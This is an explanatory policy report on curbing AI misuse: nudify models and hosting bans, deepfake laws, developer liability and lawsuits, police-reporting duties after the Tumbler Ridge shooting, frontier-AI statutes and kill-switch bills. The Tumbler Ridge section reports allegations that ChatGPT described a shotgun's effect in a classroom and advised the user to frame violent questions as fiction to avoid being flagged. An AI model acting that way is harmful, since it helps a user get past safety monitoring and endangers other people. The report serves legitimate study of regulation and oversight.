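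In a later post, Civitai said that payment processors had demanded in January that it remove all sexual material, not just moderate it better. The company created a separate site, Civitai Green, which excludes such material and accepts cards. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, cite the original site as an example of platforms that turned to cryptocurrency when mainstream processors withdrew.

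### Where the models went

After the ban, Civitai users archived more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). That number is equal to about one-seventh of the celebrity models counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a competing site, which soon restricted depictions of real celebrities under similar pressure from payment companies.

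*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of copying. The researchers searched eight hosting sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict, and used GPT-5 to classify the results. They found 23,947 such models, counting versions and copies separately. About 41 percent had copies on more than one site, and 12 percent were still available after the original site had banned them. Many banned models remained available through CivArchive, which publishes no content policy and links to files stored elsewhere. A large number of models appeared there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

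Only 935 of these models advertised the likeness of a real person. Most of the rest offered other sexual content or infringed intellectual property, so the 12 percent figure may not hold for models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues found far more models of real people, 34,439, on Civitai alone. The two studies searched in different ways, but such a large gap suggests that the ban made models of real people much less visible, even if many survived.

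Medeiros and colleagues looked for displacement on the anonymous forum 4chan, analysing 282,154 posts from June to November 2025. Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources rose briefly in July and August, soon after Civitai's ban, but the data begin after the ban, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison. One user, however, wrote that people had needed to make new private LoRAs because of the ban, and that he could not find the ones he wanted for two celebrities. Guides on the forum linked to 156 LoRAs depicting 141 famous women. These were shared directly between users' computers, so no hosting site could remove them.

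In late April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake pornography, closed after a "critical service provider" withdrew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether total activity then fell. They measured activity in forums for fake pornography on three other sites, and used forums for other kinds of pornography on the same sites to predict what it would have been without these events. One site had 737 more posts a week than predicted, and 4chan's request board had 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads on that board, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, coworkers and girlfriends.

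These results make it unlikely that the law's passage and the closure greatly reduced demand, but they do not prove that either caused the increase. Activity on one site began to rise in March, before both events. Image generators were also improving at the time, which would have increased interest in fake pornography more than in other kinds. The study ended in September 2025, eight months before the Act's removal duty took effect, so it could not measure the effect of enforcing that duty.

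### Search engines

Before it closed, MrDeepfakes was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, according to earlier research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro quote. Removing the site from search results would have left it online but made it harder for newcomers to find. Google lets people ask it to remove fake explicit images of themselves from its results. This can help a victim when searches for her name bring up the images, even if the website's operator ignores her.

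There is less evidence about the effects of delisting than about the other measures. The app stores' search tools illustrate the difficulty, since a company that blocks one term has to keep looking for substitutes. Apple's store, for example, suggested nothing to people typing "nudify", but it suggested "image to video ai nsfw" to people typing "AI NS", and that search returned several nudify apps.

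### What American and European law require

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Act covers the people who post images and the platforms that host them, but not those who make the tools or teach others to use them. A hosting site might have to delete a sample picture but could leave up the model that made it. Some 4chan users moved to Session, an encrypted messaging service, because they believed the law did not cover private groups.

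The European Union has gone further by banning some of the tools. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the ban, which is part of the AI Act's list of prohibited uses (Article 5). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the provisional agreement reached in May prohibited selling a system for this purpose or selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use.

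The requirement for safety measures matters most for the apps the Tech Transparency Project tested, because their developers rarely admit to offering a nudify service. The requirement would be harder to apply to a LoRA, which does nothing without a base model and software to run it. The ban may also be narrower than the stores' own rules. Altering an existing image does not count as manipulation if the result exposes intimate parts no more than the original did, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. A developer whose app adds bikinis to photographs will probably rely on this.

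### Berlin asks the stores to remove DeepSeek

Regulators can ask an app store to act when a foreign developer ignores them. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) decided that the Chinese company DeepSeek was illegally sending users' personal data to China, and on 6 May 2025 asked DeepSeek to withdraw its chatbot app from German stores or comply with EU rules on data transfers. When DeepSeek did neither, the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The two companies then had to review the notice and decide what to do.

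The app was still available in August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Google said it did not intend to remove it, and the regulator had heard nothing from Apple. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects to making app stores judge complicated data protection disputes, and notes that such notices are not binding. The regulator therefore needed a binding order if it wanted certainty. The objection is fair when a store must decide whether a data transfer is lawful, but much weaker for an app that digitally undresses people, because a store can test for that in minutes.

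Even a successful request would have had limited effect. People who had installed the app could have kept using it, others could have used DeepSeek's website, and the company publishes the weights of its main models.

### Lawful content and appeals

Payment companies are especially likely to get lawful content removed, because they can threaten a site's whole income over a small part of what it offers. Biometric Update's *Should payment processors dictate online safety compliance* describes how the games site Itch.io took down all its adult games to satisfy Stripe and PayPal after a campaign by an anti-pornography group. Civitai's ban on models of real people likewise made no exception for satire or for people who wanted a model of themselves. A processor has little reason to make such distinctions, since it loses only one merchant's fees if it drops a site.

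The TAKE IT DOWN Act, like older takedown rules, encourages platforms to delete doubtful images. It protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, but does not give the person who posted one a formal way to contest the removal. The short deadline helps victims, since an image can spread through a school in hours. A right to have a lawful image restored later would not slow removals.

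In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for removing content. All but the smallest must also handle complaints and let users take disputes to an outside body. These rules cover app stores and model-hosting sites, but not a payment company that drops a merchant. The creator of a lawful model could complain to the hosting site, which might agree but still refuse to restore the model for fear of losing card payments. An effective appeal would have to reach the payment company. Lawmakers could require it to identify the content it objects to and give the site time to remove that content before cutting off all payments.

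### Casual users and skilled attackers

These companies can disrupt nudify apps because the apps need a steady supply of paying customers. On the six Reddit forums that Medeiros and colleagues studied, two-thirds of the users who mentioned such an app also posted a referral link, usually to earn free credits. Promotion fell sharply after the most popular app changed its terms in October 2025 to let it cancel credits. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the app has been removed from the app store, or if he would have to buy cryptocurrency to use it.

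On 4chan, which attracts more technically skilled users, three-quarters of requests for resources were for tools that let users make images on their own. Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image got a response. But some people who asked learned to make images themselves. The researchers could follow 71 named users who began posting images during the study, and 40 of them had previously been in contact with someone who shared tools or instructions. By sharing these, skilled users weaken the effect of app removals on everyone else.

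A criminal who uses AI to break into company networks is even harder to stop this way. He needs only one capable model, which he can get as easily from a private contact as from a public site, and he can write his own software to run it. He doesn't need a store to find customers, and his income comes from extortion or stolen data. In the earlier calculation of whether a duty is worthwhile, the share who switch to another route would be close to 100 percent for these attackers. Removing a hacking tool from a hosting site may delay beginners, but anyone able to attack a well-defended company can probably find another copy.

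## Who answers for misuse: liability, reporting and audit duties

Victims of crimes committed with AI can rarely recover much from the criminal, so some sue the company whose AI he used. Ordinary negligence law governs most of these claims. Some statutes also require developers to plan for certain dangers, report them or act against the users who cause them.

### When a company is liable for a customer's crime

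A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her a loss the law compensates. Each of these is harder to prove when a customer caused the harm on purpose.

Courts distinguish between making a danger worse and failing to stop someone else from causing harm. A passer-by who overhears a stranger planning an assault generally has no legal duty to warn anyone. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship, such as a hospital's with its patient. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and nobody warned her before he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. An AI developer will usually deny having such a relationship with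 its users.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. The company need not have known who would be harmed or when, but knowing only that some customers are criminals may not be enough. A developer that sells a tool for breaking into networks can foresee break-ins, but the developer of a letter-writing model has much less reason to expect any particular fraud unless it has already flagged the account involved.

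To prove causation, the victim has to show that she would not have been harmed if the company had taken care. If a fraudster would have written the same letters with a downloaded model, the developer's failure to check him made no difference. The developer can also argue that the criminal's own decision broke the link between its carelessness and the injury. Courts reject that argument when the crime is the danger that made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar.

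### The negligence test, with an identity check

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

**B < P × L**

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. For a precaution that only lowers the risk, *P* should be the reduction in probability.

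A hypothetical developer has 2,000 customers for a tool that searches for weaknesses in company networks. It could check that each customer owns the network it wants to test. The checks would cost $200,000 a year, and delays would cost honest customers another $100,000, so the total cost, *B*, is $300,000. The checks would reduce the annual chance that a criminal signs up and does $20 million of damage from 5 percent to 2 percent.

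*P* × *L* = 0.03 × $20 million = $600,000

The checks prevent twice as much expected harm as they cost, so a developer that omits them is negligent. Suppose the developer could also lower the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent by interviewing every customer, for a further $600,000 a year. The interviews would prevent only another $200,000 of expected harm, so the law would not require them.

The result changes if criminals can switch to other models. If two-thirds of those stopped by the check would do the same damage with an open-weight model, the check would lower the risk by only one percentage point. It would then prevent $200,000 of expected harm at a cost of $300,000, and the developer could lawfully skip it. The spread of capable open-weight models can therefore reduce the care that the law requires from developers of closed models.

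Judges and juries seldom have such figures, so they often look at what other companies do, which is useful but not conclusive evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both now verify the users of their most capable hacking tools, so a competitor that sold similar tools without verifying buyers would have trouble explaining why.

### Strict liability, safe harbours and firms that cannot pay

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and in part to defective products. It gives a developer reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those a court would never have thought of, and to withhold a product that no precaution can make safe enough. But it can also make a developer too quick to refuse honest customers. Under a negligence rule, the developer has less reason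 to refuse them, because it owes nothing if it took reasonable care. However, the victim then has to prove carelessness from records the developer holds.

A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it has met a set standard, such as passing an outside audit. California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. A safe harbour makes liability more predictable and encourages companies to be inspected. But it rewards them for passing the audit rather than for preventing harm, and an auditor who depends on developers for business may not want to fail them.

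All three rules weaken when the damage is greater than everything the company owns. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that misuse of a model causes $10 billion of damage, and a $1 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $5 million, so the developer should take it. Whether it has a financial reason to do so depends on its assets:

| Developer's assets (invented) | Expected cost without the precaution | With it, under strict liability | With it, under negligence |
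|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $1,025,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 million | $1.75 million | $1 million |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $6 million | $1 million |

The smallest developer will not take the precaution under either rule, since the most it can lose is $50 million. The middle developer will take it only under negligence, where reasonable care removes all its liability. The largest will take it under both rules. A safe harbour has the same effect as negligence if the auditor requires this precaution. If the auditor would certify the model for $200,000 without it, the middle developer will buy the certificate instead, which does not reduce the danger.

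Legislators can require developers to carry insurance, as drivers must, so that there is money to compensate victims and insurers have a reason to demand precautions. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI-assisted catastrophe. A state that wants precautions against the worst harms therefore has to require them directly.

### Section 230 and a model's own answers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops many claims against American websites before a court considers whether the site was negligent. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. As Reason explains, a person defamed on Facebook can sue whoever wrote the post but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

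That protection is hard to apply to a model's answer because the developer's own system composes the answer. A developer could reply that the answer derives from the user's prompt and from training text that other people wrote. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, reports that courts had not yet resolved the question, although they had ruled on related ones. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California found that a site keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate users' posts.

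The same court refused Meta Section 230 protection in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. Scammers had advertised Chinese penny stocks on Facebook, and investors who lost money alleged that Meta's AI tools wrote some of the false text. The judge thought such text would be Meta's creation even though the scammers inspired it. The investors still lost in June because federal securities law overrode their claims, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

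Both sides have so far had reasons to avoid a ruling on whether Section 230 protects chatbots. OpenAI did not invoke it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that the company won on other grounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI did not want to risk losing the argument. Plaintiffs say that a chatbot is a badly designed product, which makes it less important who wrote its words. That approach has worked against social media companies. On 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, finding enough evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Meta expects to win on appeal.

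Section 230 will probably not protect developers from claims about what their models write. It gives more protection to sites that only store models uploaded by others. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, which may help a developer sued by a customer it has banned.

### The lawsuits so far

Few of the leading cases concern misuse in the strict sense. Two are about false statements that no user had requested, and several are about users who harmed themselves.

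| Case | Harm alleged | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement | OpenAI won without a trial, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Google's AI falsely accused a commentator of crimes | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide | Survived a motion to dismiss, May 2025; later settled |
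| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, California | Suicides and psychological harm | Court coordinated twelve suits, February 2026 |
| Soelberg estate's suit, federal court in California | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | Judge let the suit continue, April 2026 |
| Florida State University suits, federal court in Florida | ChatGPT helped the gunman in a 2025 mass shooting | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits, November 2026 |
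| Tumbler Ridge suits, federal court in California | OpenAI failed to warn police about a future killer | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits, November 2026 |

In ruling for OpenAI, the *Walters* court relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users and on OpenAI's extensive work to reduce errors, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports. That gives developers some of the benefit of a safe harbour without a statute. In *Starbuck*, the claim against Google survived, though at a much earlier stage of the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that in Delaware a claim survives if the alleged facts are merely conceivable. Among other things, Starbuck alleged that Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

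In *Garcia*, the judge let claims about the chatbot's design proceed and was not ready to treat its output as protected speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The case settled, so no court decided whether the design caused the death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the motion that led to the coordinated California proceedings. Five of the motion's eight original cases were about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The April ruling in the Soelberg case, reported in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, only rejected OpenAI's argument that a parallel suit in state court made this one improper.

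The lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting directly concern misuse. In September, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it added that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims then amended their claims, and Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported the company's renewed request for dismissal on 25 November.

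California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) describes a suit that relies on such a law. It was brought by the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an overdose after allegedly taking ChatGPT's advice on combining drugs. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that its product did not cause it, and these are its main defences when a user commits a crime.

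States have also begun to sue. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that the states accuse OpenAI of failing to protect vulnerable users, including children and elderly people. A state can seek changes in how a company operates without waiting for an individual plaintiff to prove what caused a particular death.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

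On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. An automated system flagged messages about gun violence in June 2025, and employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. They decided not to, because the company concluded that the account did not meet its standard for a referral, an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. By then Van Rootselaar had evaded the ban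 with a second account.

How strongly OpenAI's staff objected is in dispute. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the authorities. In April, the mother of a wounded girl had put the number at 12 in a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). No court has tested either claim.

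In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were details of the conversations. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine reported that OpenAI had banned her first account for discussing an attack on a well-known shopping mall. It also quoted ChatGPT describing how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom. On her second account, the chatbot allegedly advised her to present violent questions as fiction so that the system would not flag them again.

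These reports support two different claims. The first is that OpenAI should have warned the police in 2025, which depends on a duty to protect strangers from a user. The second is that ChatGPT helped with the planning, so OpenAI's own product added to the danger. The second claim avoids much of the argument about duty, but the families would have to show that ChatGPT's answers affected what she did.

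Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to the therapist in *Tarasoff* because some users, including Van Rootselaar, treated ChatGPT somewhat like a therapist. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI's argument is stronger under existing law, since California's statute on the therapist's duty requires a threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If the first account named only a mall, it did not identify anyone at the school. A court could still create a new duty for companies that have read a threat and judged it serious. The families would then need evidence that a police visit in 2025 would probably have prevented an attack in 2026.

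OpenAI also claims that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, comparing them to books and video games. That defence fits the complaint about ChatGPT's answers better than the complaint that OpenAI did not call the police. A duty to call the police would not restrict what the model says, though it might make users more careful about what they type.

The families sued in California partly because they could recover so little in Canada. Their lawyers say that Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and that relatives of a child killed in British Columbia can often recover nothing. One of the lawyers told Global News, in *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, that he would probably ask a jury for at least $1 billion. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must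 Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports the response of the province, which is also suing OpenAI, that the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States. The choice of court may affect developers' behaviour as much as the liability rule does.

### What Canada required

Ottawa first responded with political pressure, summoning OpenAI's executives in February and demanding stronger safeguards. After meeting its chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, the AI minister Evan Solomon said OpenAI had promised a direct contact with the RCMP, a report on new systems for finding high-risk users, and protocols that direct people in distress to local services. Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported in April that he complained the government still did not understand the "black box" of the company's threshold. Bruno's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*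 (2026) reports that OpenAI has since changed that threshold and told ministers it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today.

Those promises were voluntary. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in 2026 and Parliament had not passed by late September, would create a binding duty. It would require chatbot companies to publish safety plans, reduce the risk of harmful output, including encouragement of violence, and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. As Bruno describes these protocols, the chatbot would interrupt some conversations and direct the user to human help, which is different from informing the police.

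The bill's definition of a chatbot covers systems "capable of" simulating a sustained human-like relationship with a user. The law firm Osler points out in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* that the definition applies whether or not the developer intended that use. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude could therefore be covered. British Columbia's attorney general wants the Criminal Code changed as well, but Robert Diab, a law professor quoted in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), thinks existing offences and the new bill would be enough.

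British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and details of its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June, and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI went to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

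### The privacy objection

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a duty to report users to the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that such a duty would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that a low threshold would lead police to investigate people who had done nothing wrong. He sees no clear limit on which companies the duty would cover, because email and cloud storage companies also hold people's private writing. He would judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require the company to publish more about that process.

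Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers at a large developer read 10,000 alarming accounts a year and that ten of those users intend an attack. With a strict threshold for reporting, the developer reports 100 users to the police, including three of the ten. With a looser one, it reports 2,000, including eight of the ten. The looser threshold therefore adds five users who intend an attack and 1,895 who don't. Some of the wrongly reported users will be novelists, and others will be ill and may stop confiding in anyone.

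Geist's objection is convincing against a duty to search every conversation. It is weaker where a company already scans conversations and its own staff have concluded that a user is dangerous, because the intrusion has already happened. The word "imminent" is also a poor fit here, because police have the most time to help or stop someone who is still months away from an attack.

A narrower law could require developers to report a threat to life when trained reviewers find it serious and credible, even if it is not imminent. It could also require them to keep a record of close decisions about whether to report for a regulator to inspect, which would give Geist much of the transparency he wants. The law would also have to set a minimum standard of monitoring, so that developers could not avoid the duty to report by not looking for threats.

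### What the statutes require

Most AI safety statutes do not mention individual threats like Van Rootselaar's. They cover the largest developers and the most extreme harms.

| Law | Who is covered | What it requires about misuse | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
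| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety plan; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
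| China, interim measures on generative AI | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law; keep records and report them | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of service, penalties under other laws | August 2023 |
| US, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Publish risk plans, report safety incidents, submit to independent audits | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the June draft | Not law |

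China's measures are the only ones in the table that make a company act against individual users. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity has to respond and tell the authorities. This is close to the duty the Tumbler Ridge families want, but Chinese law also prohibits a wide range of political speech, so companies may have to report dissidents too.

The EU's rules also give providers some responsibility for misuse. A provider has to reduce the systemic risks it finds, which can include deliberate misuse, but it has considerable freedom in how to do so. It must also report incidents that lead even indirectly to a death, so it might have to report a shooting in which its model played a part. That report would go to regulators after the event rather than to the people in danger.

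SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. A developer can be fined for ignoring the plan it publishes, but it writes that plan itself, and neither law requires it to verify customers or close dangerous accounts. Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. California's other two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 of 2026, deal with the outside organisations that verify and audit AI systems. Better auditors could make a developer's claims about its safeguards more believable, but an audit does not by itself oblige the developer to stop a user.

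The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall outside the American approach. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the June draft federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which closely resembles California's. The definition requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight. A case in which a gunman kills eight people after asking a chatbot about shotguns would meet neither condition, nor would most of the fraud and extortion described in developers' own reports.

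### The FRONTIER Act and state law

The federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. They split it into 11 bills and introduced the frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The June draft would have required licensed auditors to inspect the largest developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. The filed bill keeps independent audits and varies its duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

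Under the bill, the government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns the power to shut down a model.

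The original package would also have punished users for misuse by doubling the fines for several kinds of fraud and for money laundering when the offender used AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

The bill's effect on state law has drawn the most opposition. The June draft would have displaced state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that this would cover California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on labelling AI content. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter. Supporters want developers to follow a single set of rules, while opponents fear that a weak federal law would replace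 stronger state ones.

Measures against misuse are difficult to sort into rules on building models and rules on using them. A state law requiring identity checks for a hacking tool regulates how a company offers a finished model. A law requiring the developer to train the model to refuse criminals regulates how the model is built, though both laws have the same purpose. In negligence cases, developers could similarly claim that a complaint about a model's training is an attempt to regulate its development. The draft preserved general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Congress should state just as clearly whether victims can still sue.

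Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California or New York could set stricter rules. Her version would also expand incident reporting. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

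## Shutdown duties: what a legal kill switch requires

No American statute requires AI developers to be able to switch off their models, though the leading developers probably can. According to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most AI labs have ways to shut down their models, but he thought lawmakers might have to make them compulsory. A kill switch law has to specify what a company must be able to stop and who may order the shutdown.

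### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which nearly became law, would have required developers of the largest models to have a "full shutdown" capability in place before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the finished model and all its derivatives, as long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included plain copies, altered versions and versions combined with other software.

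Each developer would have had to write down in advance when it would use the switch and, before using it, consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

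The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters when a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models, which would have helped if a developer refused to act or lost control of its own systems. The operator would also have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. But the penalties would have started at $50,000, very little compared with the price of renting so many chips.

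Critics of the early drafts asked how a developer could shut down copies on other people's computers. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 had more than eight million downloads in one month, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces an amendment that made this explicit, and the final text refers to models "controlled by a developer".

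Kohler (2024) explains in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still objected because she expected developers to avoid building on models that someone else could switch off. The amendment largely addressed her objection, because the original developer's switch would not have reached a copy that a start-up had downloaded and was running on its own machines. Start-ups that use a hosted model already face the risk that its owner will withdraw it. Open-weight developers had a stronger objection to another part of the bill, which required reasonable care to stop derivatives, including unmodified copies anywhere, from causing catastrophic harm. A developer would not have needed to be able to shut down those copies, but it might have been held responsible for releasing them.

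Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention the shutdown duty. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. Legislators were more cautious when they returned to the subject. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments to a later bill under which developers would only have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident.

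### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write binding rules, which it would update every year. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would work out the details.

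The text that Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has two thresholds. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The company must also operate the technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offer it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. A very successful app company could therefore have to comply, even though it could switch off only its own app, not the model behind it. A cloud provider that merely rents out chips would have no duties, unlike under SB 1047.

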